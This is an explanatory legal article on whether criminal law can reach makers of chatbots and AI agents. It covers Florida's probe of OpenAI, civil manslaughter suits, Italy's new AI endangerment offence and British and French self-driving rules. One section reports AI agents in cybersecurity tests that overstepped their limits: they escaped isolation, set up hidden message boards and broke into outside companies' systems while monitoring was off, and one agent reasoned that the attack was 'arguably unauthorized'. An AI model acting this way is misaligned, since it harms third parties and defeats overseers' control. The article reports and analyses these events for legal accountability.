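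An older French case suggests the same. A Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000 after a metal strip fell off another aircraft and burst one of the Concorde's tyres. A court convicted Continental Airlines and the Continental mechanic who had fitted the strip, but acquitted two engineers who had worked on the Concorde's design. The mechanic was the living person closest to the crash whose mistake was easy to describe. An appeal court cleared him and the airline of any crime in 2012.

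The pilots' deaths cannot fully explain why Airbus and Air France were charged with manslaughter, because the pilots of the Boeing aircraft also died and American prosecutors did not bring that charge. French law makes it easier to bring such a charge against companies, because they are exempt from its stricter test for causing a death indirectly. That test may be one reason no Airbus or Air France executive was on trial. This disappointed Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and, according to Newsday, wanted to see executives in prison.

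The families also had more power than Elaine Herzberg's relatives. In France, victims can take part in criminal proceedings and appeal when investigating judges drop a case. Without such an appeal, the flight 447 case would never have gone to trial. In Arizona, the county attorney ended the matter for Uber with a letter. But the French families waited almost 17 years after the crash for a conviction, and the fine amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue.

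The pattern Bo observed therefore reflects what prosecutors tend to do when the driver is alive and the law demands serious fault, but automation does not make it unavoidable. In the hospital case, English prosecutors would probably begin with the manager who switched off nurse approval. A French prosecutor could also charge the developer, and would not have to show that postponing the lock was grossly negligent. It would be enough to prove that someone who represented the company was careless and that this carelessness certainly contributed to the patient's death.

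## Can today's criminal law reach the makers of chatbots and AI agents?

In April 2026, prosecutors in Florida began investigating whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was criminally responsible for a mass shooting. ChatGPT had only answered questions, and a man then allegedly killed two people himself. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked systems belonging to real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. In those cases the software acted without a human choosing the target, but nobody died.

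### The Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, pleaded not guilty to murder (Gold, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, 2026). His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026, and the evidence includes more than 200 AI messages (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). The authorities allege that he asked ChatGPT about earlier school shootings and their press coverage, when the student union would be busiest, and his gun.

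Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026. If the chatbot were a person, he said, prosecutors would charge it as "a principal in first-degree murder". Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier is considering charges against OpenAI.

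Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also demanded a list of everyone working on ChatGPT and charts of the company's management on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). These documents could show who decided how ChatGPT should respond to threats, and what those people knew.

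OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had volunteered information to police and was cooperating.

The investigation later grew to include the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, because the man accused of stabbing them had also asked ChatGPT questions. It was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier called for new penalties for chatbot companies, according to *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026). By early December, no public report of charges against OpenAI had appeared.

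### Why counselling a crime requires intent

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, someone who helps with a crime is guilty as a principal only if they consciously intended it to happen. A librarian who tells a visitor when the student union is busiest is not an accomplice to what he does there. If she had answered all of Ikner's alleged questions in order, jurors might infer that she had guessed his plan, but she could have guessed it without intending the crime to happen.

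ChatGPT cannot intend anything in the legal sense, so prosecutors would have to find intent among OpenAI's staff. In a civil suit over the FSU shooting, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

American federal law is similar. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, compares two prosecutions of companies whose customers were breaking the law. One was of Backpage, a classified advertising website. Its staff edited adverts for prostitution to disguise what was being sold, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Prosecutors used this evidence to prove that Backpage's managers meant to promote prostitution, and won convictions.

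FedEx went on trial for delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings. It had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the judge doubted that prosecutors could prove the company intended the drugs to reach people illegally. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why.

OpenAI's position is closer to FedEx's, because it offers ChatGPT to the public and most people use it lawfully. But ChatGPT composed a reply to each question, while a courier doesn't read what is in a parcel. This counts against OpenAI, because *Artificial Guilt* treats detailed, tailored help as a sign of intent. At Backpage, though, people did the tailoring, and a reply that software composes automatically is very weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

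Stronger evidence might still emerge. On 1 June 2026 Florida brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). If the accusation is true, managers knew that ChatGPT could be dangerous. That knowledge could help to prove manslaughter, though it would not make them accomplices to murder.

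### Would a manslaughter charge fit better?

Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". The standard jury instructions describe this as an utter disregard for other people's safety, by someone who knew or reasonably should have known that their conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anybody at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Florida prosecutors have also charged a company with manslaughter before. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades in 1996, killing 110 people, they charged SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, but later dropped the manslaughter charges in a plea deal.

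Manslaughter is therefore the better fit on fault, but causation is a problem because a man's deliberate decision to kill came between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths. Courts are reluctant to hold a careless person responsible for someone else's later murder unless the careless person had a particular responsibility to prevent it. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the answers made a difference. If Waters is right that the information was easy to find elsewhere, the gunman could have done the same without ChatGPT.

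It is also unclear what OpenAI should have done. To spot potential killers, a company would have to monitor everyone's conversations, and Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, asks whether people want AI tools "making guesses about whether we might be using them to commit crimes" (Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026)). But a company could make its chatbot refuse questions that follow obviously from talk of a shooting, without reporting anyone to the police. If prosecutors could show that OpenAI had such a safeguard ready and left it out to save money or keep users, the case would be much more serious.

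A California case suggests how much warning a court might expect a defendant to have had. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. Neighbours and professionals had told her to muzzle and train them, and the dogs had threatened people or other animals or got out of control about 30 times before they killed a neighbour in the hallway. A jury convicted Knoller of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court ruled that she could be guilty of murder only if she had known she was endangering someone's life.

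*Artificial Guilt* concludes that an AI developer would face little risk of prosecution unless it had received similarly direct warnings, such as repeated, credible reports that people were using its model to cause specific and imminent harm. By that measure, general knowledge that a few of ChatGPT's users are violent is not enough, but a conversation that the company's staff had flagged as a plan to kill might be enough.

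The causation problem looks different when the person who dies is the user. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to kill himself. The state's highest court upheld the conviction, so words alone can be enough for manslaughter there. A chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable user in this way for months might have as much influence as Carter had. Carter knew what she was saying and to whom, but a case against a developer would have to rest on what it knew about such conversations in general and what it did to stop them.

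### Civil suits that plead manslaughter

Bereaved families have already alleged manslaughter, but in civil suits. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal campaign group, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging "product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death", and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that the chatbot led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. The other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Both survived, so only the Habib case can involve manslaughter in the strict sense.

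If the Habib family won, OpenAI would not be convicted of a crime, and the family would have to prove the alleged crime only to the civil standard.

In California, a plaintiff can use a criminal statute to help establish a civil claim. The court will presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the breach caused the harm, and the statute exists to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The defendant can still argue that it behaved reasonably. The rule is valuable when a driver has run a red light, because the plaintiff doesn't have to argue about how careful drivers behave. It helps much less when a plaintiff alleges manslaughter by carelessness, because showing that the defendant broke the manslaughter statute would require proof of criminal negligence, which is more serious than the ordinary negligence needed for compensation.

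The allegation may be more useful in other ways. California's law on unfair competition lets plaintiffs who have lost money or property ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law, including a criminal one. Evidence that OpenAI consciously disregarded people's safety could also support punitive damages, like those a Florida jury awarded against Tesla. The word "manslaughter" attracts publicity and puts pressure on a company to settle. Plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may later help prosecutors show what managers knew.

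State governments have mostly chosen civil claims as well. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *上市前夕，OpenAI被索赔133亿元*, 2026), California sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and Oregon sued the next day for $2 billion in a claim that includes negligence.

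### AI agents that attacked outside systems

Some of these state lawyers were also concerned about what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round those restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

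Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

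Several precautions were missing or failed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its released products use, to measure the most the models could do in the tests. It also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The test environment's isolation depended partly on another company's software, which had flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

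People had also missed warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the message board but decided that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, a security team fixed the problems it had found and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. The agents soon built another one, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

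OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It added a fourth incident in September. An outside testing company had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company, Irregular. In one case a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data.

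The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. It had deliberately given the agents it was testing internet access and turned off the filters against misuse. It reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

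### Why hacking laws don't apply

A person who broke into Hugging Face in this way would have committed several crimes. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover unintended damage, but the access must still be intentional. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The same Act has a more serious offence for people who are reckless about causing serious damage, for instance to human welfare, but they too must know they are acting without authority.

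OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack software in a test, not to attack another company. The law sometimes treats one person as having committed a crime through another, as when an adult sends a small child to steal, but the adult has to intend the theft.

The agents' records illustrate the gap in the law. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but might produce the solution. If a human hacker had written that, prosecutors would use it to prove knowledge. But software wrote it, and OpenAI's staff read such notes only when they investigated afterwards.

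Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth, which lawyers call wilful blindness. That might apply if OpenAI's managers had suspected that the agents were about to attack outsiders, but had restarted the tests and deliberately avoided finding out. The company says, however, that they simply did not understand what was happening. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) concludes that no existing crime squarely fits these events, and wants a new offence of failing to prevent such harm.

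Manslaughter doesn't require intent, but it is a result crime, meaning an offence that requires a specified harm to have happened. Prosecutors can't bring the charge unless someone has died, however careless the testing was. They can't charge attempted manslaughter either, because in English law and in most American states an attempt requires intending the crime's result, and a negligent killing is unintended. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers while looking for the answers and a patient had died, the same decisions at OpenAI could have led to a manslaughter investigation.

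### Were the precautions grossly negligent?

OpenAI would argue that the test had a good purpose, that the company had checked the isolated environment beforehand, and that the agents escaped by finding flaws nobody knew about. It has also been fairly candid about its mistakes. In its technical report, quoted by Axios, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead. Lawyers in a civil case would present the summary's wording as close to an admission of ordinary negligence.

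A coalition of 15 states contends that the failure was more basic, and that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, Florida cited the break-ins when it asked a court to restrict ChatGPT (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The state suits filed in October also accuse OpenAI of failing to control systems capable of unauthorised cyberattacks (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*).

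The independent investigation can't settle the dispute. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers most of the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the sighting in May, the alarm on 27 June and the decision to resume testing after the outage. Those earlier events would matter most to a court deciding how careless OpenAI had been.

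The flaws in the isolated environment were partly bad luck, although a company testing whether agents can find unknown flaws should expect them to find some. The case for gross negligence is stronger on the monitoring. OpenAI had a tool that would have caught the problem, had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and then restarted hacking tests with the tool still off. A jury could reasonably call that a serious failure by the organisation.

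Convicting an individual would be much harder. The team that saw the message board in May, the staff who answered the alarm in June and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July each knew only part of what had happened. If someone had died in England, corporate manslaughter would be the more promising charge, because prosecutors could combine these failings.

Anthropic's mistake looks more like ordinary negligence. The company relied on a contractor's test environment, and there is no sign that anyone had warned it of the open connection. But someone should have checked for one before telling a model trained in hacking that its targets weren't real. Anthropic found that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, but that finding is about the software's behaviour and doesn't mean that any employee was legally reckless.

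The UK institute's decision is harder to classify. It needed realistic tests, but it knew the agents could reach the real internet, so it had more reason than Anthropic to watch them as they worked.

Even if someone had died, prosecutors in England would have faced another obstacle to convicting an individual, because they would have had to prove a serious and obvious risk of death. The warnings at OpenAI were about agents sending messages and reaching the internet, which suggest a risk of theft or disruption more than a risk to life. The same failure would be much more dangerous in a test involving hospital equipment or a power grid.

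Developers who repeat these mistakes will have less of an excuse. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff ignore that rule and somebody dies, prosecutors can cite the rule against the company.

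## Which laws already punish careless design or oversight of AI?

Manslaughter law could not apply to the hacking incidents of 2026 because nobody had died, but Italy now has an offence that does not require a death. Since 30 September 2026, article 437-bis of its criminal code has made it a crime to leave out safety measures or human oversight for some AI systems if this endangers people. Britain and France have narrower laws for self-driving vehicles, which set out when prosecutors can pursue the company behind a car instead of the person in it.

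### Italy's new offence

In September 2025 the Italian parliament passed Law 132, a general law on AI that left the government to write new criminal offences by decree. The cabinet approved a draft on 10 June 2026 and a final version on 4 August. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the official gazette published the final version on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026.

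According to NT+ Diritto, a legal news service, leaving out the required measures carries one to five years in prison, or two to eight if this endangers state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if this endangers state security. In the June draft, the heavier sentences also applied to danger to the public at large, so articles from the summer give different figures.

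The offence in Article 437-bis applies to people who design, train, produce or market a high-risk AI system, or use one professionally. It does not cover someone who uses an AI system privately at home. According to the government's explanatory report, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the list of people covered is meant to match the roles in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that gives companies duties based on how risky their AI systems are.

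"High-risk" has the same meaning as in the AI Act. *Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026) describes two main ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an independent body to assess before sale. It is also normally high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as running critical infrastructure, assessing students or screening job applicants. A factory that makes nothing digital could therefore be using a high-risk system to screen job applicants, although a bad hiring decision rarely endangers anyone's life.

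The AI Act does not classify a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk merely because some of its users are violent, and it largely exempts research and testing before release. So Article 437-bis would probably not have applied to ChatGPT's alleged answers to the Florida gunman or to OpenAI's hacking tests. It is more likely to apply to the hospital's scheduling agent, because medical devices are among the products that need independent assessment. But the agent's developer might argue that it had sold a scheduling tool, not a medical device.

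The prosecution must next prove that the defendant left out either human oversight or technical measures suitable for preventing malfunctions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, an article on the June draft, says that judges should consider whether a measure would deal with typical malfunctions of that kind, not the exact one that occurred. A prosecutor could therefore point to a missing lock without having to explain why the agent changed a particular drip's speed.

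The omission must also have created a concrete danger to somebody's life or safety, to the public or to the state, and the defendant must have acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The June draft reduced the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, so the longest ordinary term would be four years and two months.

Rinaldini reports that the final version also has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. The hospital's operations manager would closely fit that description, because she switched off nurse approval on purpose after reading about the fault. The product director would be harder to convict. He knowingly postponed a technical safeguard, but it is doubtful that this put any patient in concrete danger while nurses were still checking every action.

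### Punishing the danger instead of the death

Manslaughter is a result crime, so it requires a death. Article 437-bis is an endangerment offence, which punishes creating a danger whether or not harm follows. Drink-driving is also an endangerment offence. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed an offence, and one who kills a pedestrian has committed a more serious one.

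Endangerment offences vary in how much danger the prosecution has to prove. For drink-driving, it need only prove that the driver was over the limit, because the law presumes that such driving is dangerous. Article 437-bis requires proof that people really were in danger. Rinaldini stresses that a gap in a company's procedures is a crime only if it caused that danger. She contrasts this with Italy's offence of spreading deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices made with AI), which is a result crime because the deepfake must have caused someone unjust harm.

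Proving a danger is easier than proving the cause of a death. In an English manslaughter trial, a developer who had skipped a safety check could rely on *Broughton* and argue that the check might have missed the fault. An Italian prosecutor would need to show only that skipping the check had left people in danger. The developer could reply that the danger might have existed even with the check, but that argument is less convincing when the check would have removed most of the risk.

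An endangerment offence also reduces the role of luck. Suppose two hospitals switch off nurse approval, and only one has a patient on potassium when the agent speeds up a drip. The two managers have been equally careless. Only one could face a manslaughter charge, but Article 437-bis could apply to both.

But prosecutors are less likely to hear about the second hospital. A death usually leads to an investigation, whereas a dangerous setting that hurts nobody may go unnoticed unless an employee reports it or a regulator inspects the system. The offence may therefore be used mostly after accidents, including those the victims survive. When someone dies, prosecutors can still consider negligent homicide, for which the ordinary sentence is six months to five years. Deliberately leaving out a safeguard can bring as long a sentence in Italy, even if nobody is hurt.

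### The model in workplace safety law

The new article takes its number from the neighbouring Article 437, which punishes anyone who deliberately removes, or fails to install, equipment meant to prevent accidents at work. The sentence is six months to five years, or three to ten years if an accident follows. Prosecutors used Article 437 after a fire killed seven workers in 2007 at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin, where the company had not installed an automatic fire-suppression system on the production line. Courts convicted executives of that offence and of killing the workers.

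The government's report to the Senato della Repubblica cites article 437 as the structural model for the new article. Both concern the failure to put a protective measure in place before anything goes wrong. The new article is wider because it covers gross negligence as well as deliberate omissions, but narrower because it requires a concrete danger, which article 437 does not mention.

The comparison works well for an obvious safeguard such as the missing lock, the software equivalent of a guard on a factory press. It works less well for a developer who tested a system in five ways and left out a sixth. An inspector can see that a press has no guard, but experts may disagree about whether the sixth kind of test was necessary.

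The government looked to medical law for the threshold of gross negligence. It cited article 590-sexies, a 2017 rule under which health professionals who follow suitable official guidelines can avoid conviction for some failures of skill. Il Sole 24 Ore expects judges to draw on medical negligence cases. They might consider the defendant's role, how much testing took place and how new the technology was. A hospital or other user might be able to show enough care by checking its supplier, requiring certificates and insisting on being told about incidents. The medical model only partly fits AI, because doctors have long had clinical guidelines and most AI developers have no official equivalent.

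### When the company is guilty

The decree also adds article 437-bis to the list of crimes for which companies can be held liable under Decree 231/2001, Italy's main law on corporate wrongdoing. The liability is formally administrative, but a criminal court decides it. A company is liable only if somebody in it committed the offence in the company's interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the advantage could be money saved on safety checks, lower staff costs or an earlier launch. Handing the technical work to an outside supplier does not automatically protect the company from liability.

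Under the draft, the fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas". A court sets the value of each quota at about €258 to €1,549, depending partly on the company's finances, so the total would be roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. This is small for a large AI developer. The additional penalties could do more damage to such a company, because a court can suspend its licences, ban it from public contracts, exclude it from subsidies or stop it advertising. The government left out the power to stop the company doing business altogether, which it considered disproportionate.

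Rinaldini points to another rule in Decree 231, which allows a company to be held liable even if nobody can identify the individual who committed the offence. That helps with the problem of many hands. Under section 250 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove that one senior manager was guilty. The Italian court must still find that somebody committed the offence, and the company has a defence if it had adopted and properly applied a suitable compliance programme. In the hospital case, the nursing time the manager saved would count as an advantage, but a public hospital would probably fall outside Decree 231, which exempts public bodies that do not operate as businesses.

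### Has the crime arrived before the standards?

Technology companies object that Italy has made it a crime to fall short of a standard that nobody has written yet. Meta makes the fullest public version of this argument in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), a submission to the Italian parliament on the June draft. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Meta argues that until then, developers cannot look up which measures are "suitable", and judges will decide only afterwards, perhaps differently for the same technology. The draft also had no safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee a company protection from prosecution.

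Meta adds that a company could satisfy the AI Act in the other 26 member states and face prosecution in Italy for the same conduct. The AI Act relies on regulatory fines. According to the submission, Denmark was the only other country to have introduced criminal provisions, and it had limited them to financial penalties. Engineers who risk prison might remove useful features from products sold in Italy. The company proposed requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant breached a specific duty that the AI Act imposes on someone in that role.

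The submission overstates its case in places. It describes the offence as carrying three to ten years in prison for endangering life, but in the draft that range applied only to people who tampered with a system and endangered the public or the state. It also says that nothing in the AI Act contemplates criminal penalties, but later acknowledges that the Act leaves member states discretion over criminal law.

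Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* quotes an unnamed source who says that Italy "has a culture where criminal liability is everywhere". The article cites the conviction of Mauro Moretti, a former head of the state railways, over the 2009 Viareggio rail disaster. That case shows that Italian courts are willing to punish executives for failures of safety management. This gives executives another reason to worry, though many victims' families would consider it a strength.

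The government had answered part of the objection in its June report to the Senato della Repubblica, before Meta made its submission. It said it had chosen gross negligence so that only glaring failures of care would be criminal. It considered it wrong to punish every departure from a technical standard, because the field is changing quickly and national, European and international standards overlap. The offence also covers only high-risk systems and concrete dangers. Rinaldini considers these limits sensible, but worries that judges could interpret gross negligence so broadly that developers become liable for any technical error.

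Meta relies on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The two junior doctors in *Misra* failed with the same argument, but they worked in a profession with settled standards. The objection is therefore strong where experts disagree about whether a measure was necessary, but weak where a developer's own tests have revealed a deadly fault with an obvious remedy. For example, a developer does not need a European technical standard to know that software should not be free to speed up a potassium drip.

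The dispute may depend on the word *previste* ("laid down" or "provided for"), which the draft applied to safety measures and NT+ Diritto also uses when describing the published decree. Defence lawyers could argue that it means the measures laid down in the AI Act, which nobody is obliged to adopt until December 2027. If they are right, the article will have little effect before then, which would mostly resolve Meta's complaint about timing. Prosecutors could reply that the decree takes only its definitions from the AI Act, and that judges can already decide which measures were suitable. If the prosecutors are right, Meta's complaint would be justified for more than a year.

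### Britain punishes companies that mislead the regulator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge", immunity from offences arising from how the car drives while a government-authorised self-driving system is in control. If the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the user is not guilty of careless driving. The user must still insure the car, stay sober and take over when the system gives proper warning, and loses the immunity by ignoring that warning. The Act would not have protected Kevin Aziz Riad, because his Tesla needed a driver's constant attention.

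Every authorised vehicle must have a company that vouches for it, but the driver's criminal liability does not pass to that company. If the vehicle drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation. The main crime for companies is giving the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholding information they should have provided. Senior managers who agreed to or knowingly allowed this can also be guilty. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury in an incident connected with the false or missing information.

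The Law Commission designed these offences with its Scottish counterpart. It reasoned that the regulator can judge a self-driving system only with the company's own data, so concealment undermines every other protection. For the more serious offence, it recommended requiring that the information relate to an increased risk of the type of incident that occurred. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that a truthful report would have saved the victim, which could be as hard as it was in *Broughton*.

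Cruise's report to the American regulator left out that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, which is close to the conduct the basic offence covers. A similar law for medical software would not apply to the director in the hospital case, because he disclosed all six failures, but it could apply to a developer who left the two altered drips out of a safety report. If a company is grossly careless but reports honestly, and somebody dies, English prosecutors would have to use the Corporate Manslaughter Act instead.

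Most of these rules have not yet taken effect. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity and prosecutors cannot yet bring charges under the new information offences.

### France makes the manufacturer answer for the driving

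In France, a driver is not criminally responsible for what the car does while an automated system is driving it within its conditions of use. During that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary manslaughter or negligent injury. The driver becomes responsible again after taking back control or ignoring the system's request to do so. These rules come from a government order of April 2021 and have applied since September 2022.

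To convict the manufacturer, the prosecution must prove a fault under article 121-3 of the criminal code, the provision at issue in the flight 447 case. For a company, ordinary negligence can be enough. The 2021 order therefore changes who the defendant is without making anyone liable for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. It also gives prosecutors an obvious company to investigate, even if several suppliers wrote the software. The tendency to blame the driver, which Bo criticised in the Uber case, has less effect when the law has already ruled out the driver as a defendant.

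The protection depends on the conditions of use, which the manufacturer has a large part in setting. If a system is meant only for motorways and a driver uses it in a town, the driver remains responsible. Under the same rule for hospital software, the operations manager would be responsible for the patient's death, because she ran the agent without the approval step that its manual required. The rule would also give developers a reason to write narrow conditions, since somebody else would be responsible for the harm in every situation they exclude. A court could limit this by finding developers at fault for selling a system that customers can easily and predictably use outside those conditions.

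## What new offences have been proposed?

The Italian, British and French laws cover only some kinds of systems, such as medical devices or self-driving cars. Several lawyers and officials want offences that apply to AI much more widely. They disagree about what should trigger a prosecution, whose fault should count, who should have to prove it, and what a court should be able to do to a guilty company.

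### Failing to prevent harm

In August 2026 Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who had led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia as a policy adviser, proposed a new crime for AI companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it, so a developer could be guilty if an agent escaped from an internal test and caused such harm.

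The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it exercised due diligence and took reasonable precautions to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

Lawyers call this a failure-to-prevent offence. The UK already has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud, and Slabe based his on the newest, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Suppose a salesman at a large company lies to customers to win orders for it. If prosecutors prove his fraud, the company is guilty too, even if no director knew about it. The company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, and it needs to prove this only on the balance of probabilities.

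Slabe makes one large change to this model by requiring harm instead of a crime. Section 199 requires somebody to have committed fraud, which involves dishonesty, but an AI agent cannot commit a crime. Under his version, prosecutors would no longer have to find a guilty human, but a company might have to defend itself even when nobody had done anything wrong.

The change also removes the causation problem that arose in *Broughton*, because the prosecution has to link the harm to the agent's conduct, not to a safety check the developer skipped. The developer would have to show that its precautions were reasonable without the check, which is hard if any competent developer would have run it.

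Slabe leaves legislators to set the threshold of harm. He was responding to the hacking incidents of July 2026, but he accepts that the damage was contained. A threshold high enough to exclude everyday software faults might also exclude those incidents. Legislators would also need to specify the type of harm. An AI agent that wins customers from a rival may cost that rival millions, but few people would want the agent's developer prosecuted for that.

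If the company is found guilty, Slabe wants the court to be able to withdraw a model, withhold one of its capabilities, or put the company on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. He expects few convictions. The offence is mainly meant to change how companies behave, and a trial would also examine their safeguards in public.

### Should the company have to prove its innocence?

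Slabe describes his proposed offence as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Jurors who found the evidence about a company's precautions evenly balanced would have to convict, whereas in an ordinary criminal trial, jurors who cannot decide whether the defendant was careless must acquit. He justifies the reversal by pointing out that the company has the evidence.

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights presumes everyone innocent until proved guilty, but the European Court of Human Rights allows some exceptions. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport, saying he expected a parcel of food, and customs officers found cannabis in it. French customs law presumed that anyone possessing smuggled goods was guilty. The court accepted the presumption because French judges had still weighed the evidence and could have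 excused him. It said countries must keep such rules within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake for the defendant.

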